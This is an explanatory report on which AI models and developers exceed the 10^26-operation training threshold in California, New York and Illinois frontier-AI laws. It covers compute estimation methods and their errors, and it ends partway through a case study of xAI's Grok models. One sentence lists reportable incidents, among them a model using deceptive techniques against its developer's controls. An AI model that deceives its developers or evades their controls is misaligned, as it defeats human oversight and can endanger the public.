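# Which AI models and developers exceed the 10^26-operation threshold in US state laws

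## What the 10^26 threshold counts and whom it covers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Developers of these models must publish certain facts about them and report serious accidents, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have many more duties.

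Some developers clearly have models above the 10^26-operation threshold, and others very probably do, which would bring them under the laws. For the rest, the public evidence is inconclusive, mainly because most developers do not publish the number of operations and outsiders have to estimate it.

### Operations and training compute

An operation is one arithmetic step on a computer chip, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Engineers usually write FLOP, for floating-point operation (floating-point is the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part). The state laws count operations on whole numbers (integers) the same way. They also count operations on high-precision and low-precision numbers equally, although chips process low-precision numbers faster.

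A model such as the one behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program has the model predict the next piece of text, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The program repeats this over trillions of pieces of text, and each piece requires some arithmetic for every parameter in use. The model's training compute is the total number of operations in this process. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second, so a single H100 would need roughly 3,200 years to reach 10^26. A cluster of 100,000 of them would need a little under twelve days at full speed, though real training runs fall well short of full speed.

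Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training is all later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, receives scores and shifts towards behaviour that scored well.

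### The definitions in the three laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that learned from broad data, is meant to produce general rather than specialised output, and can adapt to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because the definition requires generality, a system that only forecasts the weather would fall outside the law however much computing its developers used to train it.

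A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the 10^26-operation threshold. The status therefore starts when the training run starts, and it applies whether the developer releases the model or keeps it for internal use.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are entities that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. The revenue can come from any line of business, so a frontier developer with no sales counts as large if a retailer with revenues above $500 million owns it. Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenues, a growing frontier developer can become a large one on 1 January without training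 another model.

New York adopted nearly the same text, but only after replacing an earlier version. Under the bill that legislators passed in 2025, a frontier model needed more than $100 million of computing costs as well as 10^26 operations, and the law applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but objected that its obligations lacked "adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the cost tests and repeats California's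 definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer almost word for word, including the clause about runs that have only begun.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538, whose official short title is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Law firms disagree on whether it was signed on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026) or 7 July (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

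Latham & Watkins call the threshold definitions in the three states "materially identical", and for nearly every purpose they are. One small difference is that the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, in the present tense and without the words about intention that California and New York include. If a company starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations and abandons it halfway, it appears to be a frontier developer in California and New York on the wording alone, but its status in Illinois is less clear.

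The laws also differ in territorial scope. New York's applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. The registration duty in Illinois has a similar territorial limit. These limits matter little for companies that offer their models across the United States, but they affect how far the laws reach foreign firms.

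### What goes into the total

All three laws count the operations used in the original training run plus any the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other "material modifications" to an earlier foundation model. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and then 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model, although neither stage alone exceeds the threshold.

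A model's total also includes the compute used to train the models it was built from. If the same developer builds a second version on top of the finished model and uses another 2 × 10^25 operations to train it, the second version's total is 1.3 × 10^26. If the developer instead goes back to the pre-trained base and makes a different product with 2 × 10^25 operations of post-training, that product's total is only 9 × 10^25. On the natural reading of the text, it is under the threshold, even though it shares most of its training with a model that is over. Companies release many variants under one family name, so a single verdict on the family can be wrong for some of its members.

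A company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's model does not appear to become a frontier developer by doing so. Suppose a start-up downloads a model built with 5 × 10^26 operations and adds a tiny amount of fine-tuning. The total computing used to make the resulting model is over the threshold, but the definitions in California and New York appear to exclude the start-up because they count the computing that "the person has used", and the start-up itself used very little. The Illinois definition lacks those words, but the most natural reading of it gives the same result.

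It is less clear whether the count includes small trial runs, abandoned large runs, and the computing used to generate training data with existing models. None of these appears in the statutory list, but the laws provide that the count "shall include" the listed items, which does not clearly exclude others. A developer whose model is at 9 × 10^25 operations when only the listed items are counted, and at 1.2 × 10^26 on a broader count, could defend either figure. The choice makes no difference for a model at five times the threshold, which is one reason the largest models are the easiest to judge.

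### One question about the model, another about the firm

The laws cover a developer if any of its models has ever exceeded 10^26 operations. The developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and report accidents involving that model, only if the model itself exceeds the threshold.

SB 53 can still cover a developer whose newest model falls below the threshold. Suppose a company called Quillon trains a model, Q1, with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and has $800 million in revenue that year. In 2026 it uses a more efficient method to train Q2, a better model that takes only 6 × 10^25 operations in total. Q2 is not a frontier model, so Quillon can release it in California without a transparency report. But Quillon is still a large frontier developer, because it trained Q1 and its revenue for the previous year exceeded $500 million. It still has to publish a safety framework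 for its frontier models and send California summaries of the risks from using those models internally.

California's definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and has no end date, so Quillon would still meet it after retiring Q1. Most of the duties, though, concern frontier models that a firm deploys or uses, so a firm that had retired all of its frontier models would have few duties left. New York's law applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates in the state, so it would probably stop covering Quillon entirely once Q1 was retired.

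The two questions also require different evidence. One model clearly over the threshold is enough to show that the laws cover a firm, even if all its other models are in doubt. The chance that a firm has crossed the threshold is at least as high as the chance for its most heavily trained model, and it can be higher because another model, including an unreleased one, may also have crossed it. Suppose outsiders give one of a firm's models a 60 per cent chance of being over and another a 50 per cent chance. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the chance that at least one model is over would be 80 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). In practice, both estimates often rest on the same assumption about the firm's chips or methods, so they tend to be right or wrong together and the true figure is closer to 60 per cent.

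### What each tier has to do

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report need only include the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer can include this information in a system card or model card, a longer document that many companies already publish with a model.

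Every frontier developer also has to report critical safety incidents to the state. The term covers death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, or by loss of control of a model. It also covers a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk, and any actual harm from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon.

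Large frontier developers have extra duties. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk and protects its models from theft. Their transparency reports must summarise the results of those risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Of the three states, only Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

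| | Who | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency report for each new frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Published frontier AI framework | Large only | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
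| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Registration with the state | Large only | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | Large only | No | No | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| Highest penalty per violation | Large only | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |

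The last row affects how much the estimates matter, because in all three states the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $100 million in revenue is legally required to publish its transparency report, but the penalty sections do not apply to it. So a dispute over whether a model took 8 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 operations matters most when the company behind it, or that company's owner, has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

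### Official lists and disclosure of training compute

California's SB 53 does not require covered developers to register or the state to name them. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the penalty is $1,000 for each day of delay. Both states must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Registered firms also share the cost of administering the law, which gives each a small financial reason to want its competitors on the list.

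New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, with filings due by 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a company or product. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of firms that must register, but this is the outlet's reading, not an official one. The statute sets no date for the first list. On 17 November, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

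Once the lists exist, they will be the best public evidence of which developers exceed the threshold, because a company that files is accepting that it has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. They will help much less with individual models, since the required statement identifies the developer, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, but no models. A company's absence from a list will prove little, because it may earn less than $500 million, keep its models out of the state, or have failed to file.

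No state requires developers to disclose training compute, either to the public or to the government. Neither the transparency report nor the disclosure statement has to include it. New York's new office could in principle change that, because the law lets it add to what the statement must contain and consider further reporting rules. In Illinois, auditors will start work in 2028 and will have access to any materials they reasonably need. Those may well include compute figures, but developers can remove trade secrets from the published version of the audit report.

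A company's published safety framework is also weak evidence that it exceeds the threshold, because the California Legislature found that major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily before the law existed.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply to it. It must also consider "external verifiability", with the stated aim of definitions that people other than the developer can check.

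## How outsiders estimate training compute, and how far off they can be

Researchers and governments often cite training-compute figures from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that has collected data on AI models, chips and data centres since 2021. Its public database covers models from 1950 onward and held more than 3,700 in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Staff record what they can find or work out about each model's training compute, parameters, training data and hardware. They normally add a major model within two weeks of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, though some entries have no compute figure. Unlike the state laws, the database calls a model "frontier" if it ranked among the ten with the most training compute when it was released, so its bar rises as models grow, while the legal threshold stays at 10^26 operations.

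If a developer publishes its training compute, the institute uses that number. Otherwise the staff estimate it from the hardware or from the size of the model and its training data. If they know too little about either, they use the model's test scores. A developer's total stock of chips provides another check because it limits how much computing the developer could have done.

### Estimating from chips and time

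The hardware method multiplies the number of chips the developer used, the operations each chip can do per second, the length of the run in seconds, and the utilisation, which is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the run achieves. Utilisation is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database's methods, gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical range for large runs.

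At 35 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s does 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 in about 33 days. It would need 39 days at 30 per cent and 23 days at 50 per cent. Whatever the cluster's size, 10^26 operations take about 79 million H100-hours at 35 per cent utilisation, and between 56 and 93 million across the typical range of 30 to 50 per cent.

A wrong guess about utilisation usually changes the result by less than a factor of two, but missing facts about the run itself can change it more. A company may say only that training took "months", which could mean two or eight. It may also leave out the number format. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. The laws count both kinds equally, so a developer that trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could cross the threshold in about half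 the time on the same chips. The guide gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single chip for a week. Its paper does not report the number format or whether the training used the chip's specialised circuits, and those two gaps could change the estimate by a factor of four.

Even a rough hardware estimate can show that a model exceeds 10^26 operations if the training run was large enough. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, relying on company statements that it calls "often vague". At 35 per cent utilisation, the model would fall below 10^26 only if the chip-hour estimate were three times too high. If that estimate is right, utilisation would have to be below about 11 per cent.

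### Estimating from parameters and data

The other direct method needs no information about chips. It uses the formula

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from the arithmetic that each parameter takes part in. When the model processes a token, each parameter needs about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again, so four more. If the developer runs through the same data more than once, each pass counts.

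Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or 9.9 × 10^25, operations. That is just short of the 10^26 legal threshold, which the model would cross at roughly 33.4 trillion tokens.

An estimate that counts all of a model's parameters, instead of only the active ones, can wrongly put the model over the threshold. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides most of the parameters into groups and uses only a few groups to process each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for any one token, and is trained on the same 33 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 2 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who put the full 2 trillion into the formula would get 4 × 10^26 and conclude that the model was far over the threshold.

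The formula is an approximation even when both inputs are right. The guide works through the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's chatbots. Counting the arithmetic layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10^18 operations. The short formula, applied to the paper's reported 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is more than a third too high, mainly because about 62 million of those parameters sit in look-up tables that need almost no arithmetic. The error is smaller for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, because these tables make up a much smaller share of them.

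Compute figures also depend on what counts as one operation. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, and Epoch AI counts this as two operations, which matches how chip makers usually state speeds. A developer that counted the pair as one would report half as much compute.

Epoch AI prefers this method to the hardware method when it has enough information for both, because the latter requires a guess about utilisation. This method works best for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. Even then, the developer may not disclose how much data it used, and any error in the number of tokens causes a proportional error in the estimate.

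### Estimating from test scores

For many closed models, neither the hardware nor the parameters are public. Outsiders can then try to guess a model's training compute by comparing its scores on standard tests (benchmarks) with those of models whose compute is known. This method, called benchmark imputation, gives some indication of compute because models trained with more of it generally score better.

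Epoch AI used test scores to estimate training compute for a list of the largest models that it published in mid-2025. It collected scores on many tests, such as MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For each test, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute it knew. For a model of unknown compute, it read off the compute that matched the model's score on each curve and used the median of these estimates.

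Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same amount of computing, so a curve fitted to older, less efficient models would overestimate a newer model's compute. To reduce this error, the staff fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024. The curves are also almost flat near a test's maximum score, so a difference of one or two points can correspond to a very large difference in compute. Taking the median over many tests limits the effect of any one of them.

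To test the method, the institute applied it to models whose compute it already knew. It removed a model from the data, fitted the curves without it, estimated its compute from its scores and compared the estimate with the real figure. It also removed three Llama 3 models together, so that closely related models would not influence the curves.

| Model removed | Actual training compute | Estimate from scores | Error |
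|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
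| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The worst was for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, where the estimate from its scores was nearly five times the computing its developer used. The estimate for Llama 3 405B, the largest model in the test, was about a third too low.

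These errors determine how far from 10^26 an estimate must lie before the verdict is safe. Suppose that 95 per cent of errors are smaller than a factor of 5, that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Such a curve has an average error of 2.2, the same as the institute found, so it is a reasonable fit. It gives these chances:

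| Estimate from test scores | Chance that the true figure is over 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 2–3% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 20% |
| 10^26 | 50% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 80% |
| 3 × 10^26 | 91% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 97–98% |

To place a model above or below 10^26 operations with 95 per cent confidence, an estimate has to be over about 3.9 × 10^26 or under about 2.6 × 10^25. A wider margin would be wise, because the check covered only seven cases and none of the models used more than 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Nobody has shown that the method is equally accurate at 10^26. Five of the seven estimates were too high, and efficiency gains since then would push estimates for newer models up too. Epoch AI declined to use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. A low estimate for a recent model is therefore more trustworthy than a high one.

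The institute does not use the method for reasoning models either. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and it tends to score better the longer it works. The computing it uses to answer is not part of its training compute, so curves fitted to models that answer at once would overestimate its training compute. Most of the leading developers' top models since 2025 have been reasoning models, so benchmark imputation is of little use for the models that matter most for the 2027 laws.

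### What a developer's chips allow

The size of a developer's chip fleet limits how many operations it can use. In September 2026 the institute published estimates of the fleets of the five developers it believes have the most computing power: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it). The estimates cover the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

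Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's* (2026) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers relative to an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

How many of these chips a developer would use for a single training run is uncertain. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and development and inference (running finished models for users), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent more on research and development than on inference in 2025, with Epoch AI estimating $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion in computing for each. Anthropic has since started to publish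 a measure of how it divides its computing, which it describes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

The last two columns give the days each developer would need to reach 10^26 operations with one-tenth of its chips at 35 per cent utilisation. One-tenth seems a fair guess for a single large run. The fleet sizes, in thousands of H100-equivalents with 90 per cent intervals, come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

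| Developer | Fleet, end of 2024 (thousands) | Fleet, end of 2025 (thousands) | Days to 10^26, end of 2024 | Days to 10^26, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 (276–485) | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | 86 | 19 (15–26) |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | 79 | 21 (13–33) |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,717) | 158 | 28 (19–39) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,638) | 133 | 33 (20–55) |
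| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 635 (587–787) | 163 | 52 (42–56) |

At the end of 2024, a run of 10^26 operations would have occupied a tenth of any of these fleets for two and a half to five and a half months. A year later, a tenth of any of them could have completed it in under two months, even at the low end of the intervals. Using a fifth of a fleet would halve these times.

The evidence behind the five fleet sizes varies. The figure for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because the company has stated how many chips it has in its main data centres. The institute's launch announcement put the median slightly lower, at 615,000. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the institute converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales in each period. As a check, it also estimated the fleet from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. The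 two estimates were close for 2025 (1.74 million against 1.64 million) but further apart for 2024 (384,000 against 506,000).

The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo to investors from its competitor OpenAI, which estimated it at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips, but the memo could also be wrong. Google's and Meta's chip purchases are fairly clear, but the shares that go to their AI divisions are uncertain. The institute estimates that DeepMind gets 46 per cent of Google's working chips, but the share could be anywhere from 32 to 67 per cent. By the institute's own description, its figure for Meta's split between AI research and the systems that recommend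 posts and advertisements is rough.

These are the newest complete estimates, but they are already old because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI puts SpaceXAI at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, after it rented one of its data centres to Anthropic. A tenth of those chips would need about 30 days to reach 10^26 operations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Forecasts in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) imply that OpenAI and Anthropic would each roughly quadruple their capacity during 2026. If so, a tenth of OpenAI's chips would now reach 10^26 in about five days, and a tenth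 of Anthropic's in about a week.

For these five developers, the ceiling rules out almost nothing. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running for a year at 35 per cent utilisation, could do about 1.9 × 10^28 operations, or 190 times the threshold. Having enough chips to easily train a model above 10^26 operations is also only weak evidence that a developer did so, because it may have used its computing for many smaller models, experiments or serving users.

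The ceiling is more informative about small developers. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months (with an interval of 6 to 14 months) do not make economic sense, because a developer that started later could catch up using better chips and methods. Over nine months at 35 per cent utilisation, it takes about 12,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations. A developer that has never had access to that many is very probably below the threshold. This check has to count rented chips as well as owned ones, and companies do not always announce what they rent.

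### What the confidence labels mean

Each entry in the database has one of three labels, each of which stands for a 90 per cent interval around the recorded value. The true value should be within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, in either direction, for a "Confident" entry, within a factor of 10 for a "Likely" one, and within a factor of about 31 for a "Speculative" one. The interval excludes 10^26 only if the recorded value differs from 10^26 by more than the label's factor.

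| Label | Factor either way | Safely over the threshold | Safely under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | Over 3 × 10^26 | Under 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 | Over 10^27 | Under 10^25 |
| Speculative | 31 | Over 3.1 × 10^27 | Under 3.2 × 10^24 |

Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, is the largest that Epoch AI knows of. So a "Likely" or "Speculative" entry alone can't establish that any model in its data exceeds the threshold. Outsiders would need other evidence, such as a statement from the developer.

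Epoch AI labels a training compute figure "Confident" if the developer reported it directly, or if it is a hardware estimate in which only the utilisation is a guess. Further gaps, such as an unknown number format, can lower the label to "Likely". Epoch AI usually uses "Speculative" when its staff had to assume credible ranges for the training time and the hardware. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example, because that estimate relies on secondhand reports.

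Each label covers training compute, parameter count and dataset size together, and the most uncertain of the three decides the label. A model with well-documented training compute can therefore get a poor label because its dataset size is unknown. The list of large models that the institute published in 2025 instead uses the labels "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative". GPT-4 is "Low-precision" on that list, so the two sets of labels do not match one for one.

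### Computing that the estimates leave out

A published estimate may not cover everything the laws count. The database's main compute figure covers pre-training, along with any pre-trained models that the developer used as components. Fine-tuning has a separate column, and a March 2026 copy of the database on the data-sharing site DataHub also has columns for post-training compute and for compute used to make synthetic data. Since the legal total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, someone who checks only the main column can put a model below the threshold when it is above.

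Outsiders find it hard to estimate the compute used in reinforcement learning because developers hardly ever disclose how many tokens the model wrote and learned from. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If a model with 500 billion active parameters wrote 10 trillion tokens and learned from each once, the total would be 4 × 10^25 operations, or 40 per cent of the threshold. Estimates based on hardware would be too high if they assumed the usual 35 per cent of maximum speed for the whole period, because chips usually run slower when a model is writing than in pre-training.

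Synthetic data raises a harder legal question. This is text that one model writes and a developer uses to train another. Often the writer is a large model and the learner is a smaller, cheaper one, a practice called distillation. Suppose a model with 500 billion active parameters, itself trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, writes 10 trillion tokens. That takes about 10^25 operations. The developer then trains a smaller model, with 100 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens that include the synthetic ones, which takes 2 × 10^25. The smaller model's total could be any of three figures:

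- 2 × 10^25, counting only its own training
- 3 × 10^25, adding the computing that produced the synthetic text
- 3.3 × 10^26, adding the training of the larger model as well

Only the last figure is over the threshold, and it has the weakest support in the laws. The laws count an earlier model's training when the new model is a modified version of it, but the smaller model was trained from scratch. The laws don't make clear whether the computing that produced the text counts, but in this example it makes no difference.

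If one company made both models, the larger one already makes it a frontier developer, so the answer affects only whether the smaller one needs its own transparency report. If another company made the larger model, its training run does not seem to count, just as it does not for a start-up that fine-tunes another developer's model. It is less clear who has used the operations when a developer pays another company for text written by its model.

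Estimates from test scores (benchmark imputation) are also likely to overstate the compute of distilled models, because a small model that learned from a much stronger one can do better on tests than its own training compute would suggest.

Later changes to a model cause a similar mismatch. Epoch AI's list of large models does not count versions built on the same base separately, so an update that takes a model over the legal threshold would not appear as a new entry.

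Most of these omissions make the published figure lower than the legal one, but it can be higher when a company builds its model on another developer's base model. The database includes the base model's training compute, so an entry well over 10^26 operations could belong to a firm that the laws do not cover.

### How old the published estimates are

The institute's public list of the largest models dates from mid-2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold, because the European Union's AI Act uses that figure. The list has 33 models, eight of them without a numerical estimate. Another 22 models are probably under 10^25, but the staff could not confidently rule them out. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates over 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is labeled "Speculative".

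To find candidates, the staff reviewed recent releases from companies known to have enough chips, such as Google, Meta and OpenAI. They also searched test leaderboards for models whose scores matched those of known large models, and checked the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These searches would miss models that developers use only internally, although the laws cover them.

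The database has grown since then, but its information on the largest models has not kept up. A September 2026 summary from Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, some of which may well have used more computing. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025".

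## xAI: Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which has operated as SpaceXAI since July 2026, is the clearest case of a developer above the threshold. Grok 3, which it released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 operations, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Both figures are outside estimates based on public statements by xAI and Musk and the known speed of the chips.

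### Grok 3

xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus opened at the start of September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, as Fortune (2024) reported. That fits the start date for Grok 3 that xAI (2025) gives in a disclosure of its training data, "on or about September 2024". The model came out on 17 February 2025, so all of its training had to fit into about 24 weeks.

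The main unknown is how much of that time the run took. These are the totals that 100,000 H100s would reach, using 16-bit arithmetic:

| Length of run | At 30% utilisation | At 35% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7.8 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 60 days | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 90 days | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| 168 days (all 24 weeks) | 4.4 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^26 |

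Grok 3 would be under the 10^26-operation threshold only if xAI used the cluster for about a month or less. A 90-day run would stay under it only if utilisation was below 13 per cent.

The first 100,000 chips would have needed 152 days at 35 per cent utilisation to reach Epoch AI's figure of 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which is near the most they could have done. But xAI doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days, according to Sacra's *xAI's Colossus GPU Advantage*. If all the new chips went straight to Grok 3, the run would have reached that figure in early January 2025.

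xAI said that Grok 3 took ten times as much computing as Grok 2, which Epoch AI puts at 3.0 × 10^25 operations. That would put Grok 3 at about 3 × 10^26, a third less than Epoch AI's own estimate but still three times the threshold. Epoch AI grades its estimate "High-precision", the best grade on its 2025 list. The estimate would have to be 4.6 times too high for Grok 3 to fall under the threshold, so this report counts Grok 3 as above it.

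### Why Grok 2 falls short

Grok 2 came out in August 2024, before Colossus opened, so xAI had to train it on a much smaller cluster. *Grok*, a page on the model-tracking site LifeArchitect.ai, estimates that the cluster had more than 25,000 H100s. Its guesses for the model are 600 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. From those guesses, the formula based on parameters and data gives 5.4 × 10^25 operations if every parameter was active, and less if some were not.

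The chip count alone does not show whether Grok 2 reached 10^26 operations. At 35 per cent utilisation, 25,000 H100s would reach 3 × 10^25 operations in 40 days and 10^26 in 132 days. xAI says that it began training Grok 2 in about February 2024, which left enough time for a run of 10^26 if xAI had kept the whole cluster on it.

The tenfold ratio is better evidence. If Grok 2 had taken 10^26 operations, Grok 3 would have taken 10^27. At 35 per cent utilisation, Colossus could have done only about 7.4 × 10^26 operations by Grok 3's release, even with 200,000 chips from early December. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10^27, but calls them dubious. Grok 2 is therefore probably below the threshold, but the laws cover xAI either way because of Grok 3.

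### Grok 4

Grok 4 appears to share most of its training with Grok 3. xAI gives the same start date for both, September 2024, and its slides at the Grok 4 launch showed the same amount of pre-training for each. The difference was in reinforcement learning, which xAI said it had increased about tenfold. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3's pre-trained base, the legal total for Grok 4 includes the compute used to train that base, which would put Grok 4 over the threshold even without its reinforcement learning.

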